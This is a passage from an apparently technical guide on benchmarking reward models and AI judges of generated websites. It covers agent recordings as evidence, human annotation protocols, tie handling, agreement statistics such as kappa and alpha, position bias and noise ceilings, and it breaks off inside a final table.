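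Neither kind of visual evidence helped GPT 5.6 Luna significantly. Chi and colleagues suspect that it is tuned for code and makes poor use of pictures, since even one screenshot lowered its accuracy. But Luna did benefit from interaction when it operated games itself to check a list of requirements, because it could choose each action to answer a particular question. The preference test gave it two finished recordings, and working out what was important in them may be harder.

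The team also trained a reward model, starting from Qwen3.5-9B, on 20,160 earlier pairs. Its best reported accuracy is inconsistent: in the introduction, interaction raises it from 68.2% to 70.2%, while the results section gives 69.7% for a model trained on the full code and 70.8% with interaction. The two sets of figures may come from different amounts of code, because the team also trained versions on the main file alone, but the introduction doesn't specify. The recordings appear to have added between one and two points. Both accuracies with interaction are above the best judge's 69.1%.

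A version trained on recordings without code scored 69.0%, only slightly below the 69.7% with full code. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to score websites whose source isn't available.

The reward model's limit of 32,768 tokens per candidate complicates the comparison between code alone and code with a recording. With the full code alone, 10% of inputs reached the limit, and adding an iterative recording raised that to 60%. The loader kept the images whole and cut the code, so the model with a recording often received less code than the model without one. The recording might have helped more with a larger limit.

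### Which part of the recording helps

The recordings contain pictures, a log of the actions and, except when the clicking is random, the agent's reasons for them. In a separate study with 3,327 pairs of games, Chi and colleagues trained reward models on different inputs. Code alone gave 68.6%, and adding the written log and reasons gave 68.7%. Adding the pictures gave 70.2%, with or without the text. The pictures therefore produced all the measurable gain, so the reward model was not simply copying the agent's opinions.

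Without code, a reward model scored 64.4% when it saw only the first frame, 67.8% with four frames, and 69.3% with all 26, so about 70% of the gain came from the first three added frames. The first frame of a game is often a title screen, and the next few may be enough to show whether the game starts and what it looks like. Sharper screenshots made almost no difference, with accuracy between 64.9% and 65.3% at all the resolutions tested.

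Larger reward models were not a substitute for better evidence:

| Reward model, tested on games | Code | Code and screenshot | Code and iterative recording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 68.8% | 68.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.6% | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69.8% | 70.7% | 71.4% |

The smallest model, given a recording, did about as well as the largest given only code, and perhaps slightly better. Recordings also cost money, so this result doesn't show which option is cheaper.

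In the main experiment, simulations and games gained the most of the seven categories from iterative recordings, which added an average of 2.8 points for simulations and 1.7 points for games over code and a screenshot. Across all categories and set-ups, 14 of 28 comparisons showed a significant improvement, one showed a significant decline and 13 showed no clear difference. For a brand's landing page, a good screenshot may already contain most of what a recording would show.

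### The recording depends on who made it

A recording of a website depends on the agent that makes it, because a better agent finds more. Chi and colleagues tested a reward model trained on iterative recordings, without showing it code. On the same websites, it scored 70.1% with iterative recordings and 67.3% with recordings of random clicking.

They also replaced GPT 5.4 Mini's recordings of the games with Qwen3.5-27B's. The reward models' accuracy fell by about 3 points, although the games and labels stayed the same. With these poorer recordings, the 9B model dropped to 67.4%, below the 68.6% that a model of that size reached from code alone on nearly the same pairs.

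Chi and colleagues blame the weaker agent, but that may be only part of the reason. The reward models had trained on GPT 5.4 Mini's recordings, so any unfamiliar style might have lowered their accuracy. A different swap is better evidence that quality matters. When a reward model trained on recordings of random clicking was given iterative recordings, its accuracy rose from 68.0% to 68.9%, even though the iterative recordings were also unfamiliar.

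Two reward models are comparable only if they receive the same recordings. Benchmark builders should therefore publish a fixed set of recordings, along with the name and version of the agent that made them. Developers who want to use their own agent can enter a separate ranking, which would measure the agent and reward model together.

### Why clicking did worse in WebDevJudge

The agent that operated live pages in WebDevJudge scored 60.6%, far below GPT-4.1's 70.3%, even though a live page should provide the best evidence. A judge can go back to it and test whatever it is unsure about.

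Much of that gap comes from how the two judged the pages. GPT-4.1 compared both pages directly, which is easier than grading them separately. The agent, UI-TARS-1.5, graded one page at a time against a yes-or-no rubric, and a program then compared the two totals. When GPT-4.1 read the code and graded one page at a time with the same rubric, it scored 65.0%, about 4 points higher than the agent.

The 502 feature checks mentioned earlier, a set called WebDevJudge-Unit, help explain what was going wrong. Li and colleagues took 105 prompts, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write up to five checks for each, and generated a page to run them on. A person then tried every check on the page. The counts in the table follow from the published precision and recall:

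| Judge | Features passed | Of these, really working | Precision | Recall | Checks judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UI-TARS-1.5 operates the page | 238 | 196 | 82.4% | 70.3% | 377 of 502 |
| GPT-4.1 reads the code | 348 | 251 | 72.1% | 90.0% | 377 of 502 |
| DeepSeek-V3 reads the code | 375 | 261 | 69.6% | 93.5% | 370 of 502 |

UI-TARS-1.5 and GPT-4.1 were right equally often but tended to make different errors. GPT-4.1 passed 97 broken features and failed 28 working ones, while the UI-TARS-1.5 agent passed 42 broken features and failed 83 working ones.

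The agent's mistake of failing features that work is probably more harmful than a judge's generosity when comparing two whole pages. A judge that is too generous tends to be generous to both pages, so much of the error cancels out. But if an agent can't get past the sign-up form on one page, it will fail every feature behind that form, and the page can lose to a worse one that has no sign-up. The agent also had a step limit, which ranged from 5 for a simple interaction to 15 for a complex one.

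The checklist can cause errors by being too specific, too general or wrong. Li and colleagues found that some plans written from vague prompts were too general to separate two pages. One of the unit tests, which no page should pass, asked the judge to scroll up through old chat messages and listed the user being logged out as the expected result.

They also tried combining the two methods. For interactive features, the combined judge accepted a feature if either the agent or the code reader accepted it. This raised GPT-4.1 from 65.0% to 66.2% and DeepSeek-V3 from 66.3% to 67.6%, a gain of about eight pairs each. The rule is a surprising choice because the agent can accept features the code reader rejected but can't overrule its false passes, and catching those was the agent's main strength. If the two methods' errors in the unit tests were independent, the rule would recognise 97% of working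 features but only about 46% of broken ones.

### Why the 2026 result is different

Chi and colleagues changed several things at once. Their main agent was a year newer and no longer had to work through a rubric. It only made a recording, and a separate judge or reward model chose the winner. That model usually received the code and a screenshot too, so it could still find a button the agent had missed, whereas in WebDevJudge a missed button became a failed check.

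Nobody has tested these changes one at a time. The newer agent clearly helped, since weaker recordings lowered accuracy. But it can't fully explain the improvement, because even random clicking, which takes no skill, provided some of the benefit. Using interaction as additional evidence, without letting the agent decide the result, was probably at least as important.

Agents still make mistakes when they do decide. Tsai and colleagues had an agent run prepared tests on generated pages and mark each result as full, partial or no completion. People agreed with the agent on 82 to 86 of 100 samples, depending on which model had generated the pages. In a related test, agreement was 80.0% with a limit of 5 steps and 86.7% with 15. Running out of steps explained 6.7% of results at the lower limit and none at the higher one, but failures to find the right element on the page rose from 3.3% to 9.0%,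 so allowing even more steps may not help much. A builder who uses such an agent should log the reason for each failure, so that a working button isn't marked as broken because the agent couldn't find it.

### Which evidence to supply

A sensible package for each candidate would contain the source code, the built page, a full-page screenshot and an iterative recording. The benchmark builder can then score every reward model on code alone, code with the screenshot, and code with the recording. If a model's scores hardly differ, its developer can leave out the recordings.

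The score that matters most to a developer is the reward model's accuracy with the kind of evidence it will receive in use. Chi and colleagues used random clicking when they trained a website generator, because iterative recordings would have been too slow and expensive. Accuracy with careful iterative recordings would overstate how well a reward model performs in such a run, so the developer should look at its accuracy with recordings of random clicking.

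## Collecting the labels and measuring agreement

Once every page runs the same way for everyone, the builder can ask people to compare them. The instructions and voting buttons need as much thought as the choice of annotators, because whether two people appear reliable can depend on whether they can answer "tie".

### An annotation procedure

A workable procedure for one pair of websites is:

1. Show the annotator the prompt and both running pages, without the generators' names and with left and right assigned at random.
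2. Ask which page looks better before the annotator clicks on anything.
3. Have the annotator try the same short task on both pages, such as putting an item in the basket, and then ask which page works better.
4. Ask whether each page is acceptable, and which is better overall.
5. Get a second annotator's answers independently, and a third's if the first two differ on the overall winner.

Even if the names are hidden elsewhere, a web address can contain the name of the tool that built the page, so *UI-Bench* removes such clues from its addresses. Annotators may still recognise a generator by its style. That was unlikely in UI-Bench, where only 21 of the 194 experts had used an AI tool to build a website or application, but it is more likely among people who compare generated pages every day. After each vote, *BigCodeArena* tells users which models they compared, so regular visitors can learn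 the models' habits. Paid annotators don't need to be told, although public users may enjoy finding out.

Annotators shouldn't see each other's votes. *UI-Bench* cites an experiment in which a single early up-vote raised a post's final score by about 25%.

Placing the pages at random prevents a habit of choosing the left one from favouring any one generator, but the habit still adds noise. The builder can check for it by counting how often the left page wins. Without this habit, the left page should win about half of 1,000 votes that have a winner, and a share above 53% or below 47% would be hard to explain by chance.

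A minimum viewing time does little to ensure that annotators examine a page carefully, because they can leave it open while doing something else. UI-Bench had its experts view each whole page in full-screen mode before voting, which at least prevented votes based only on the top of the page. Setting a task, such as testing the shopping basket, does more to ensure care and gives all annotators some experience of the same function. The task should come from the prompt, and annotators should be free to explore afterwards so that the label covers more than that function.

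To limit careless votes from fatigue, UI-Bench asked each expert for 60 votes in two sessions of 30, preferably a day apart. The experts were volunteers, and the 4,075 votes average about 21 each, so some evidently stopped during the first session. Builders who rely on volunteers should expect this and shuffle the pairs separately for each person, or the pairs at the end of the list will get hardly any votes.

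### Who the annotators are, and how many to use

Researchers often label the data themselves. *WebDevJudge* had two of its authors label its pairs, and *BigCodeArena* lists 15 of its authors as data annotators, apparently the same 15 volunteers who added conversations to the public ones. Authors know the task well and work without pay. But they have spent months discussing what a good page is, so they may agree with each other more than strangers given the same instructions would. A benchmark builder can check this by having a few outsiders relabel 100 pairs.

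UI-Bench's ten tools and 30 prompts make 1,350 possible pairs of sites, so each pair received about three votes on average. Some received more because the platform chose pairs partly to make the ranking more precise. Three votes per pair are plenty for ranking ten tools, since every tool appears in hundreds of comparisons, but they are less adequate as labels for single pairs. If 70% of all experts would prefer page A, a majority of a three-expert panel will choose it only 78% of the time.

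Asking for a third vote only when the first two differ saves money without changing any majority, because a third person can't outvote two who agree. But the extra votes are all on difficult pairs, so agreement calculated from every vote would look too low. The builder should calculate it from the first two votes on each pair.

### Three protocols compared

Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoder*, trained an agent to build and revise websites, then had professional annotators compare its work with that of four other models. Their protocol differs from those of UI-Bench and BigCodeArena in nearly every respect:

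| | *UI-Bench* | *BigCodeArena* | Dou and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who votes | 194 invited professionals | Public users and 15 volunteers | Annotators with front-end experience |
| What they see | Whole web pages | Running programs, with editable code | Screenshots |
| Main question | Which would you be more likely to deliver to a client? | Which answer is better? | Which meets the requirements better? Looks come second |
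| Ties | Not allowed | "Tie" or "both bad" | Allowed under a strict rule |
| Separate votes | None | Optional | None |

The UI-Bench question is meant to discourage votes based purely on personal taste, since a designer who dislikes pink can still recognise that a pink page is right for the client. UI-Bench describes its subject as visual craft, but anyone choosing a site for a client would also reject one whose menu didn't work, so the votes probably reflect both visual craft and functionality. Only 127 of the 194 experts on the panel listed design among their roles.

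BigCodeArena asks annotators for one overall vote, offers optional votes on correctness, efficiency, explainability, maintainability, and interface design, and encourages them to give reasons. These extra answers can explain why a page lost, which an overall vote can't, but the people who choose to give them may be unusually careful or annoyed. A benchmark that needs separate labels for function and looks should require votes on both from everyone and drop the other categories if they take too long.

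BigCodeArena users can also edit the code before they vote. Editing is a good way to find out how serious a bug is, but someone who fixes a page and then votes for it has judged a page that the reward model will never receive. Turning editing off would be safer when collecting benchmark labels.

Dou and colleagues had annotators first check, for each requirement, that the content was there, the results matched the specification, and the screenshots showed the interaction working. Annotators considered visual fidelity and overall usability only after these checks. A site that didn't start lost automatically, and annotators could declare a tie only if two sites met essentially the same requirements and had no clear visual gap between them. This is close to the correctness gate described earlier, except that a person applies it and can disregard a trivial fault.

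The weakness of this protocol is that annotators had to put function first but saw only screenshots of the finished site and of each round of work. According to their comments, they disagreed mainly about interactions, such as whether a filter narrowed the list correctly. Despite the strict rule, 54 of the 160 comparisons were ties. The screenshots may have increased that number, because two sites that differ only when someone uses them look equally good in pictures.

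Counting ties together with wins can make a result sound more impressive, especially when there are many ties. Dou and colleagues report that their agent won or tied at least 72.5% of its comparisons against each opponent. Against the model it was trained from, it won 13, tied 17 and lost 10, so the agent won or tied 75% of these comparisons and the older model won or tied 67.5%.

A builder could combine the better parts of these protocols by blinding annotators and limiting session length as UI-Bench did, letting annotators use the running pages as BigCodeArena did, and giving them Dou and colleagues' order of priorities for the overall vote.

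### Which tie buttons to offer

A forced choice is quick and prevents annotators from choosing "tie" to avoid thinking, but it makes them guess when they have no preference, as probably happened in DesignPref.

A single "tie" button means raters don't have to guess, but it mixes pairs of good pages with pairs of useless ones. A "both bad" button separates them, but it can hide a clear preference for one of two bad pages, a problem Li and colleagues saw in the WebDev Arena votes.

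Asking two questions avoids both difficulties but adds two clicks per pair. The annotator first marks each page as acceptable or unacceptable, then chooses the better page or "no clear difference". If both pages are unacceptable, the annotator can still prefer one.

The instructions also have to define "no clear difference". Without a definition, one annotator will use it for pages that are almost identical, and another for any pair where each page has some advantage. A simple definition is "you would be equally happy to receive either page." Li and colleagues told annotators to state a preference whenever there was an important, noticeable difference in quality.

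### WebDevJudge's rubric tree

For harder decisions, WebDevJudge's annotators also had a rubric, which Li and colleagues arranged as a tree with three main branches:

- Intention covers the purpose of the page. For a book review site, one item might be that the page is for reviewing books.
- Static quality covers what is visible without interaction, such as a field for the book's rating.
- Dynamic behaviour covers what happens when someone uses the page. It separates single steps, such as typing a review, from longer sequences, such as submitting the review or filtering a list.

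Each branch divides into smaller parts until every "leaf" is a yes-or-no test of one feature. The average tree has 3.6 leaves for intention, 15.6 for static quality and 10.6 for dynamic behaviour. Adding up the results by branch can show, for example, that a page meets nearly all the static requirements but few of the dynamic ones.

Writing a tree by hand took about 20 minutes, not counting research into the subject. At that rate, writing trees for the 654 pairs in the final benchmark would have taken about 218 hours, so the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro write most of them.

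The annotators generally gave working functions priority over looks, and used looks to decide between two pages that both worked well. They used the tree as a guide for difficult decisions, but didn't simply count the leaves each page passed.

Li and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of pairs on which two people gave the same answer:

| Comparison | Pairs | Ties counted | Ties left out |
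| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two annotators, no rubric | 100 | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Annotators and the original users, no rubric | 100 | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Two annotators, human-written rubric | 50 | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Third annotator, generated rubric | 50 | 90.0% | 95.1% |

The last two rows cover the same 50 pairs. Because the third annotator's agreement was high, the team concluded that generated rubrics were good enough for the rest. Two annotators agreed on 89.7% of a sample of the final labels. Since this figure covers only a sample, most of the other pairs may have had only one annotator.

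### Most of the gain came from ties

The human-written rubric raised agreement by 27 points with ties counted, but by only about 4 points with ties left out. This suggests that the annotators had mostly disagreed about when to call a tie.

If "ties left out" means dropping every pair that either annotator called a tie, only three sets of whole numbers fit the published agreement rates for the 100 pairs without a rubric, which are 65.0% with ties and 91.3% without. The annotators agreed on 63 of the 69 remaining pairs, 42 of 46, or 21 of 23. In all three cases, they chose opposite pages on just 2 to 6 pairs, while exactly one of them called a tie on 29 to 33 pairs.

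The same calculation for the 50 pairs with a human-written rubric gives one or two opposite choices and two or three pairs that only one annotator called a tie. The rate of these one-sided ties fell from about 30% to about 5%. Opposite choices were already rare without the rubric, so it could not reduce them much.

It isn't clear that the rubric tree raised agreement. The instruction to state a preference instead of defaulting to a tie might explain much of the increase, and the two annotators may also have learned each other's standards from the earlier pairs. A builder can test this by giving one group only the tie rule and another group both the rule and the rubric. If the results are similar, the builder can avoid writing 654 rubrics.

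Ties don't explain all of the disagreement between the annotators and the original users. Even with ties left out, annotators and users chose opposite pages about 23% of the time, compared with 9% for the two annotators with each other. The users knew what they had wanted, but the annotators probably tested the pages more thoroughly, and we can't tell from these percentages who was right.

### Whether a rubric creates agreement by narrowing the question

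A narrow enough question can easily produce a high agreement rate. If a benchmark builder asked which page had more buttons, nearly everyone would agree, and the labels would be worthless. WebDevJudge's rubrics may have a milder version of this fault. Every leaf in a rubric tree has to describe something that an annotator can mark as implemented or not, which rules out "pleasant to use". When annotators use the tree to decide a close pair, they may choose the page with more of the listed features even though they would rather use the other one.

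The counts above partly address this objection. Without a rubric, the annotators rarely preferred opposite pages, so the rubric had few such conflicts to suppress. It mostly led them to agree on whether a difference was large enough to matter.

Li and colleagues found that judges comparing two pages without any criteria matched the labels about as often as judges that used the rubrics. This also suggests that the labels don't merely repeat the rubrics, because if they did, the rubrics should have helped more. But this is weak evidence, because judges often apply rubrics badly, as when they rejected the equivalent rating row.

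The objection still applies to pairs that would have been ties without the rubric. The rubric may have helped annotators notice a real difference, or they may have chosen between equally good options by counting features. To find out, the builder could show those pairs to ten new people without the rubric. If most of the panel prefers the rubric's winner on 80% of the pairs, the rubric has probably helped annotators see a real difference. If the figure is close to 50%, the builder should relabel those pairs as ties.

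The builder should also decide how much each branch of a rubric counts before anyone sees the results. When Li and colleagues scored judges' answers to the rubrics, they gave intention a weight of 1, static quality 3 and dynamic behaviour 2. Half the score therefore came from visible, non-interactive features, although the human annotators were told to put function first. A judge could fill in every leaf correctly and still choose a different winner from an annotator who followed the instructions.

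### Cohen's kappa on 200 pairs

Raw agreement is hard to interpret because people sometimes agree by luck, and they do so more often when there are fewer answers to choose from. Cohen's kappa is a chance-corrected measure for two annotators:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of pairs on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share expected if each annotator kept their own overall mix of answers but assigned them to pairs at random.

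Suppose two annotators label 200 pairs. They both choose A on 60 pairs, both choose B on 60, and both call a tie on 10. They choose opposite pages on 10 pairs, and only one of them calls a tie on the remaining 60. If the disagreements are evenly balanced, the counts look like this:

| | Second says A | Second says B | Second says tie | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First says A | 60 | 5 | 15 | 80 |
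| First says B | 5 | 60 | 15 | 80 |
| First says tie | 15 | 15 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 80 | 40 | 200 |

The annotators agree on 130 of 200 pairs, or 65%. Each chooses A 40% of the time, B 40% and "tie" 20%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36. Kappa is therefore (0.65 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.45.

Dropping every pair that either annotator called a tie leaves 130 pairs, and the annotators agree on 120 of them (92%). Each annotator chooses A in half of these pairs and B in the other half, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is about 0.85. The annotators' answers haven't changed, but a reader who sees only 0.85 will think the labels are much cleaner than one who sees only 0.45.

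If the annotators had to choose, and guessed whenever they would otherwise have called a tie, they would agree on about 155 of the 200 pairs, or 77.5%, for a kappa of 0.55. For comparison, the value for DesignPref's forced choices was about 0.25.

WebDevJudge reports only raw agreement percentages, but we can roughly estimate its kappa from the possible counts. If the two annotators used ties equally often and chose each side equally often, kappa with ties counted was between 0.37 and 0.47 without a rubric and about 0.87 with a human-written one. This improvement is too large to be luck, even though the samples are small. Only 50 pairs were labeled with a rubric, so the true raw agreement for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%.

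### When one answer is much more common

Raw agreement is most misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. Dou and colleagues had a judge grade finished websites in three independent sessions, operating each site anew in every session. It gave 89.8% of 999 checklist items the same grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, in all three sessions. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because strong generators earn the top grade on most items. If 85% of all grades were 3, three graders assigning grades at random in that proportion would all give the same item a 3 61% of the time.

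The judge did much better than that, so its grades are fairly stable. But stable grades can still be wrong, because the judge could miss the same fault in every session. Two human annotators can also agree and both be wrong, for example if neither tries the page with a keyboard.

The mix of answers, and therefore kappa, also depends on how the builder assigns the names A and B. Suppose two annotators each prefer a new generator to an old one on 80% of the pairs, and they agree on 85% of the pairs, with no ties. If the builder assigns the names at random for each pair, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. If A always means the new generator, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.53.

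The lower kappa measures how much the annotators agree beyond their shared tendency to favour the new generator. It is the better one to report for a reward-model benchmark, because a reward model could also pick most of the winners just by recognising the new generator. Builders should also report what the label names mean, because two kappas can't be compared without that information.

### Krippendorff's alpha for larger panels

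Cohen's kappa needs the same two annotators throughout. On most projects, dozens of people each label some of the pairs, and some pairs have more labels than others. Krippendorff's alpha works in these cases, as long as it leaves out pairs with only one label:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same pair of pages. D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset.

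Alpha can also weight some disagreements more heavily than others. In the simplest version, any two different answers count as a full disagreement, and alpha for the 200 pairs is 0.45, the same as kappa. But choosing A against B is a more serious conflict than choosing A against a tie. To reflect this, the builder can score A as −1, a tie as 0 and B as 1, and square the difference between the two answers. A disagreement between A and B then counts as 4, and a disagreement between either one and a tie counts as 1.

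Across the 200 pairs, the 10 opposite choices add 4 each and the 60 pairs that only one annotator called a tie add 1 each, so the observed average squared distance, D_o, is 100/200, or 0.5. Labels drawn at random would have an average squared distance of about 1.60, so alpha is 1 − 0.5/1.60, or 0.69.

The same annotators' results can now appear in four ways:

| Treatment of ties | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
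| --- | --- | --- |
| A tie is a separate answer | 65% | 0.45 |
| No tie button, so annotators guess | 77.5% | 0.55 |
| A tie is halfway between A and B | 65% | 0.69 |
| Pairs with any tie are left out | 92% | 0.85 |

All four ways of handling ties are legitimate if the builder explains the choice. Treating a tie as a separate answer is best for a benchmark that asks reward models to predict ties. Leaving ties out makes sense if the benchmark keeps only pairs with a clear winner, but the builder should then publish how many pairs they removed. How ties affect a reward model's own score is a separate matter.

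Builders who ask annotators several questions about each pair should calculate alpha separately for each question. Annotators might reach 0.8 on which page works better and 0.3 on which looks better, and a single value for the overall vote would hide that difference. Calculating alpha by type of website is also useful, since one confusing group of prompts can lower the value for the whole dataset.

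### When to keep every label

The majority vote is a convenient label when nearly all annotators agree. For judgments of appearance, though, the builder should keep every individual label, because a close split may reflect real differences in taste that the majority vote would hide.

When annotators judge whether a page works, a lone dissenter may have found a bug that everyone else missed. Dou and colleagues describe a page that calculates the price of handwritten postcards. For 499 cards it should have shown $344.31 but showed "$344.30.9999999992724". The page was correct for the four other quantities tested. Four annotators who each tried a round number would have passed the page, and a majority vote would have overruled the one person who typed 499.

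When annotators disagree about whether a feature works, someone should check it again rather than settle the label by majority vote. Annotators should record what they tried and what happened so that someone else can repeat the test. If the fault is real, the benchmark's builder can correct the label, even if most annotators disagreed.

The original answers should stay in the dataset after such corrections. People who have discussed a pair will naturally agree about it, so builders have to measure agreement on the answers annotators gave before any discussion.

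## Scoring a reward model against the labels

Once the labels are settled, a builder can score a reward model by counting how often it picks the labelled winner. The score depends on how the builder treats ties and the order of the pages. How good a score is also depends on the labels, since 70% can be close to the best possible score on one benchmark and mediocre on another.

### How ties affect the score

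WebDevJudge has 654 labels, 109 of which are ties. A reward model that always picks a winner gets every tie wrong, so it can score at most 83.3% (545 of 654), and picking winners at random scores about 42%. Chi and colleagues removed all ties from ArenaWebdevPreferences, so the same model could reach 100% there, and random picks score 50%. A score of 70% on one benchmark is therefore not equivalent to 70% on the other.

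A builder can handle ties in at least three ways:

- Leave the tied pairs out and report two-way accuracy on the decided pairs, meaning those with a labelled winner.
- Give half credit on every tied pair, whichever page the reward model picks.
- Allow "tie" as an answer and report three-way accuracy.

If a reward model always picks a winner, half credit for ties raises its highest possible score on WebDevJudge to 91.7% and its expected score from guessing to 50%. Half credit adds the same 54.5 points to every such model's total, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

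Three-way accuracy needs a threshold for how close two scores must be to count as a tie. In WebDevJudge's main experiment, judges rated each page from 1 to 5 on 13 criteria, and Li and colleagues recorded a tie if the two pages' totals differed by no more than one point. A developer can set a similar threshold for a trained reward model, but should choose it on pairs from outside the benchmark so that it isn't fitted to the benchmark's labels.

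A high three-way accuracy is also weak evidence that a reward model recognises ties. Suppose on a group of close pairs, the page with the higher score is the labelled winner 45% of the time, the label is a tie 35% of the time, and the other page wins 20% of the time. Calling all these pairs ties would lower accuracy on them from 45% to 35%. Ties make up only a sixth of WebDevJudge, so a developer who tunes the threshold for accuracy will probably end up with a reward model that rarely predicts a tie.

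Reporting two-way accuracy and testing ties separately is more informative. The builder can repeatedly draw one tied pair and one decided pair at random and count how often the reward model's score gap is wider on the decided pair. A result of 50% means the gaps contain no information about ties, and 100% means every tied pair has a narrower gap than every decided pair. This test needs no threshold and works for scores on any scale.

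### WebDevJudge's results as of late 2025

Li and colleagues tested 17 general-purpose models as judges. Each model rated the pages one at a time and, in a separate run, compared the two pages in a pair. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Pages rated alone | Pages compared | Pages compared, decided pairs only | Ties recognised, out of 109 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9% | 70.3% | 83.5% | 5 |
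| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.2% | 70.2% | 82.2% | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.9% | 69.0% | 80.7% | 11 |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.8% | 68.7% | 79.8% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 65.8% | 76.7% | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.0% | 54.7% | 58.5% | 39 |
| Human | | 84.6% | | at least 8 |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages. GPT-4.1's overall score of 70.34% corresponds to 460 correct pairs, and its 83.49% on decided pairs corresponds to 455, so it labelled 5 ties correctly. The human score of 84.56% corresponds to 553 correct pairs. Only 545 pairs are decided, so at least 8 of the correct human answers must be ties.

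GPT-4.1, the best judge, scored about 14 points below humans. It missed 104 ties and got 90 decided pairs wrong, so missed ties made up more than half of its errors. Much of the gap may therefore come from judging when to call a tie, and less from judging which page is better. Recognising ties isn't enough, though, as Qwen2.5-14B found 39 but was right on only 58.5% of the decided pairs. This is probably because it often rated the two pages nearly equally, whatever they were like.

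These models are at least a year old, and newer judges probably do better. But a judge that always picks a winner can't score above 83.3%, so comparisons across years should also include scores on the decided pairs.

### Comparing pages and rating them alone

All 17 models did better when they compared the two pages than when they rated each page alone. Li and colleagues describe the average gain as over 8 points, and the published scores average 55.4% for rating alone and 65.8% for comparing, a gain of about 10 points. A judge rating pages alone has to apply the same standard for a 3 or a 4 to every page, while a judge comparing two pages only has to consider the difference between them.

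Yes-or-no rubrics reduced this problem. When GPT-4.1 graded each page alone, its score on decided pairs rose from 69.7% with the 1-to-5 ratings to 74.5% with a rubric. It reached 81.3% when it used the same rubrics and saw both pages together.

A trained reward model can do well even though it normally scores each page separately. Chi and colleagues' reward model worked this way and was slightly more accurate than their best judge, which saw both websites. Training on comparisons puts all of a reward model's scores on a common scale, which an untrained judge with a five-point rating scale doesn't have.

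A developer can also turn a judge's comparisons into scores. In *UI2Code^N*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reproduce interface screenshots as code. The model made several attempts at each screenshot, and a judge compared every pair of attempts that rendered. Each rendered attempt scored one plus its number of wins, with a tie counting as half a win, and an attempt that didn't render scored −1. Eight rendered attempts require 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The comparisons took only 2.2% of the time in each training round, because generating and rendering the code took much longer.

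Judges also agree with each other more often when they compare two pages than when they rate each page alone. In WebDevJudge, two judges generally gave the same answer on more than 75% of pairs when comparing, and on about 50 to 65% when rating.

If two judges were each right on 80% of the decided pairs, made independent errors, and picked at random on the ties, they would agree on about 65% of all pairs. The judges' actual agreement, above 75%, suggests that they share many of their errors. A builder therefore can't use agreement among several judges in place of human labels, and a vote among judges will correct fewer errors than it would if their errors were independent.

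### Judging each pair in both orders

Li and colleagues also had three judges repeat their comparisons with the two pages swapped. A judge should prefer the same page both times, but the verdicts matched on 83.3% to 89.6% of pairs, depending on the judge and the instructions. GPT-4.1 without criteria was the least consistent. It favoured whichever page came second in both orders on 15.8% of pairs, and whichever came first on 0.9%. With the 13 criteria and an instruction to avoid position bias, its verdict still changed on 14.8%.

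Accuracy alone would have hidden this habit of choosing the second page. When GPT-4.1 judged without criteria, swapping the pages changed its accuracy by only 0.3 points. The first and second pages win about equally often in WebDevJudge, so the habit gains about as many correct answers as it loses. If the second page had won 80% of the decided pairs, the same habit would have raised the judge's score considerably.

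As a remedy, Li and colleagues tried counting a changed verdict as a tie, but this lowered the accuracy of all three judges in the main experiment. GPT-4.1 fell from 70.3% to 68.3%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 70.2% to 68.3%, and DeepSeek-V3 from 67.1% to 64.4%. The rule would have worked better if judges had changed their verdicts mainly on pairs labelled as ties, but such pairs were no more common among the changed verdicts than pairs labelled as wins or losses.

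On a benchmark without ties, the builder can average the accuracy over both presentation orders, as Chi and colleagues did. Suppose a judge picks the right page in both orders on 62% of pairs, picks the wrong page in both on 24%, and changes its verdict on 14%. Its average accuracy is 62% plus half of 14%, or 69%. If the builder instead requires the right answer in both orders, the score is 62%, and the score for random guessing falls from 50% to 25%.

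The average accuracy over both orders is the better estimate of how often a single comparison will be right when a developer randomises the order. The benchmark should also report the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict changes with the order, because a developer can avoid some errors by running both orders and setting those pairs aside. A reward model that scores each page separately has no order effect, so one pass is enough.

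### The noise ceiling

GPT-4.1 agreed with the labels on 83.5% of WebDevJudge's decided pairs. On ArenaWebdevPreferences, newer judges and a reward model trained for the purpose reached only about 70%. The two benchmarks differ in their websites, their evidence and their labels. WebDevJudge's labels come from experts who worked with rubrics, while each label in ArenaWebdevPreferences is one user's vote. If another user would often have voted differently, even a perfect reward model will be marked wrong on some pairs.

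The noise ceiling is the highest expected accuracy a reward model can reach, given how much the labels vary. A builder can estimate it from how often two people agree. When people compare two pages without a tie option, let m be the share who prefer the more popular page, so m is between 0.5 and 1. A reward model does best by picking the popular page, which matches a random person's label with probability m. Two random people agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², because they can both choose the popular page or both choose the other one.

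Let a be the average agreement between two people across all pairs, and C the average of m, which is the noise ceiling. Then:

$$a \le C \le \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

The lower limit holds because m² + (1 − m)² is never larger than m when m is between 0.5 and 1. For the upper limit, solving m² + (1 − m)² = a for m gives the expression on the right. This expression is concave in a, so for a given average agreement, the average m is lower when agreement varies between pairs than when it is the same on every pair.

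If two people agree on 80% of pairs, the ceiling is between 80% and about 89%. It is 80% if everybody agrees on 60% of the pairs and people split evenly on the other 40%. It is 89% if opinion on every pair splits about 89 to 11. The range is wider when agreement is low:

| Agreement between two people | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
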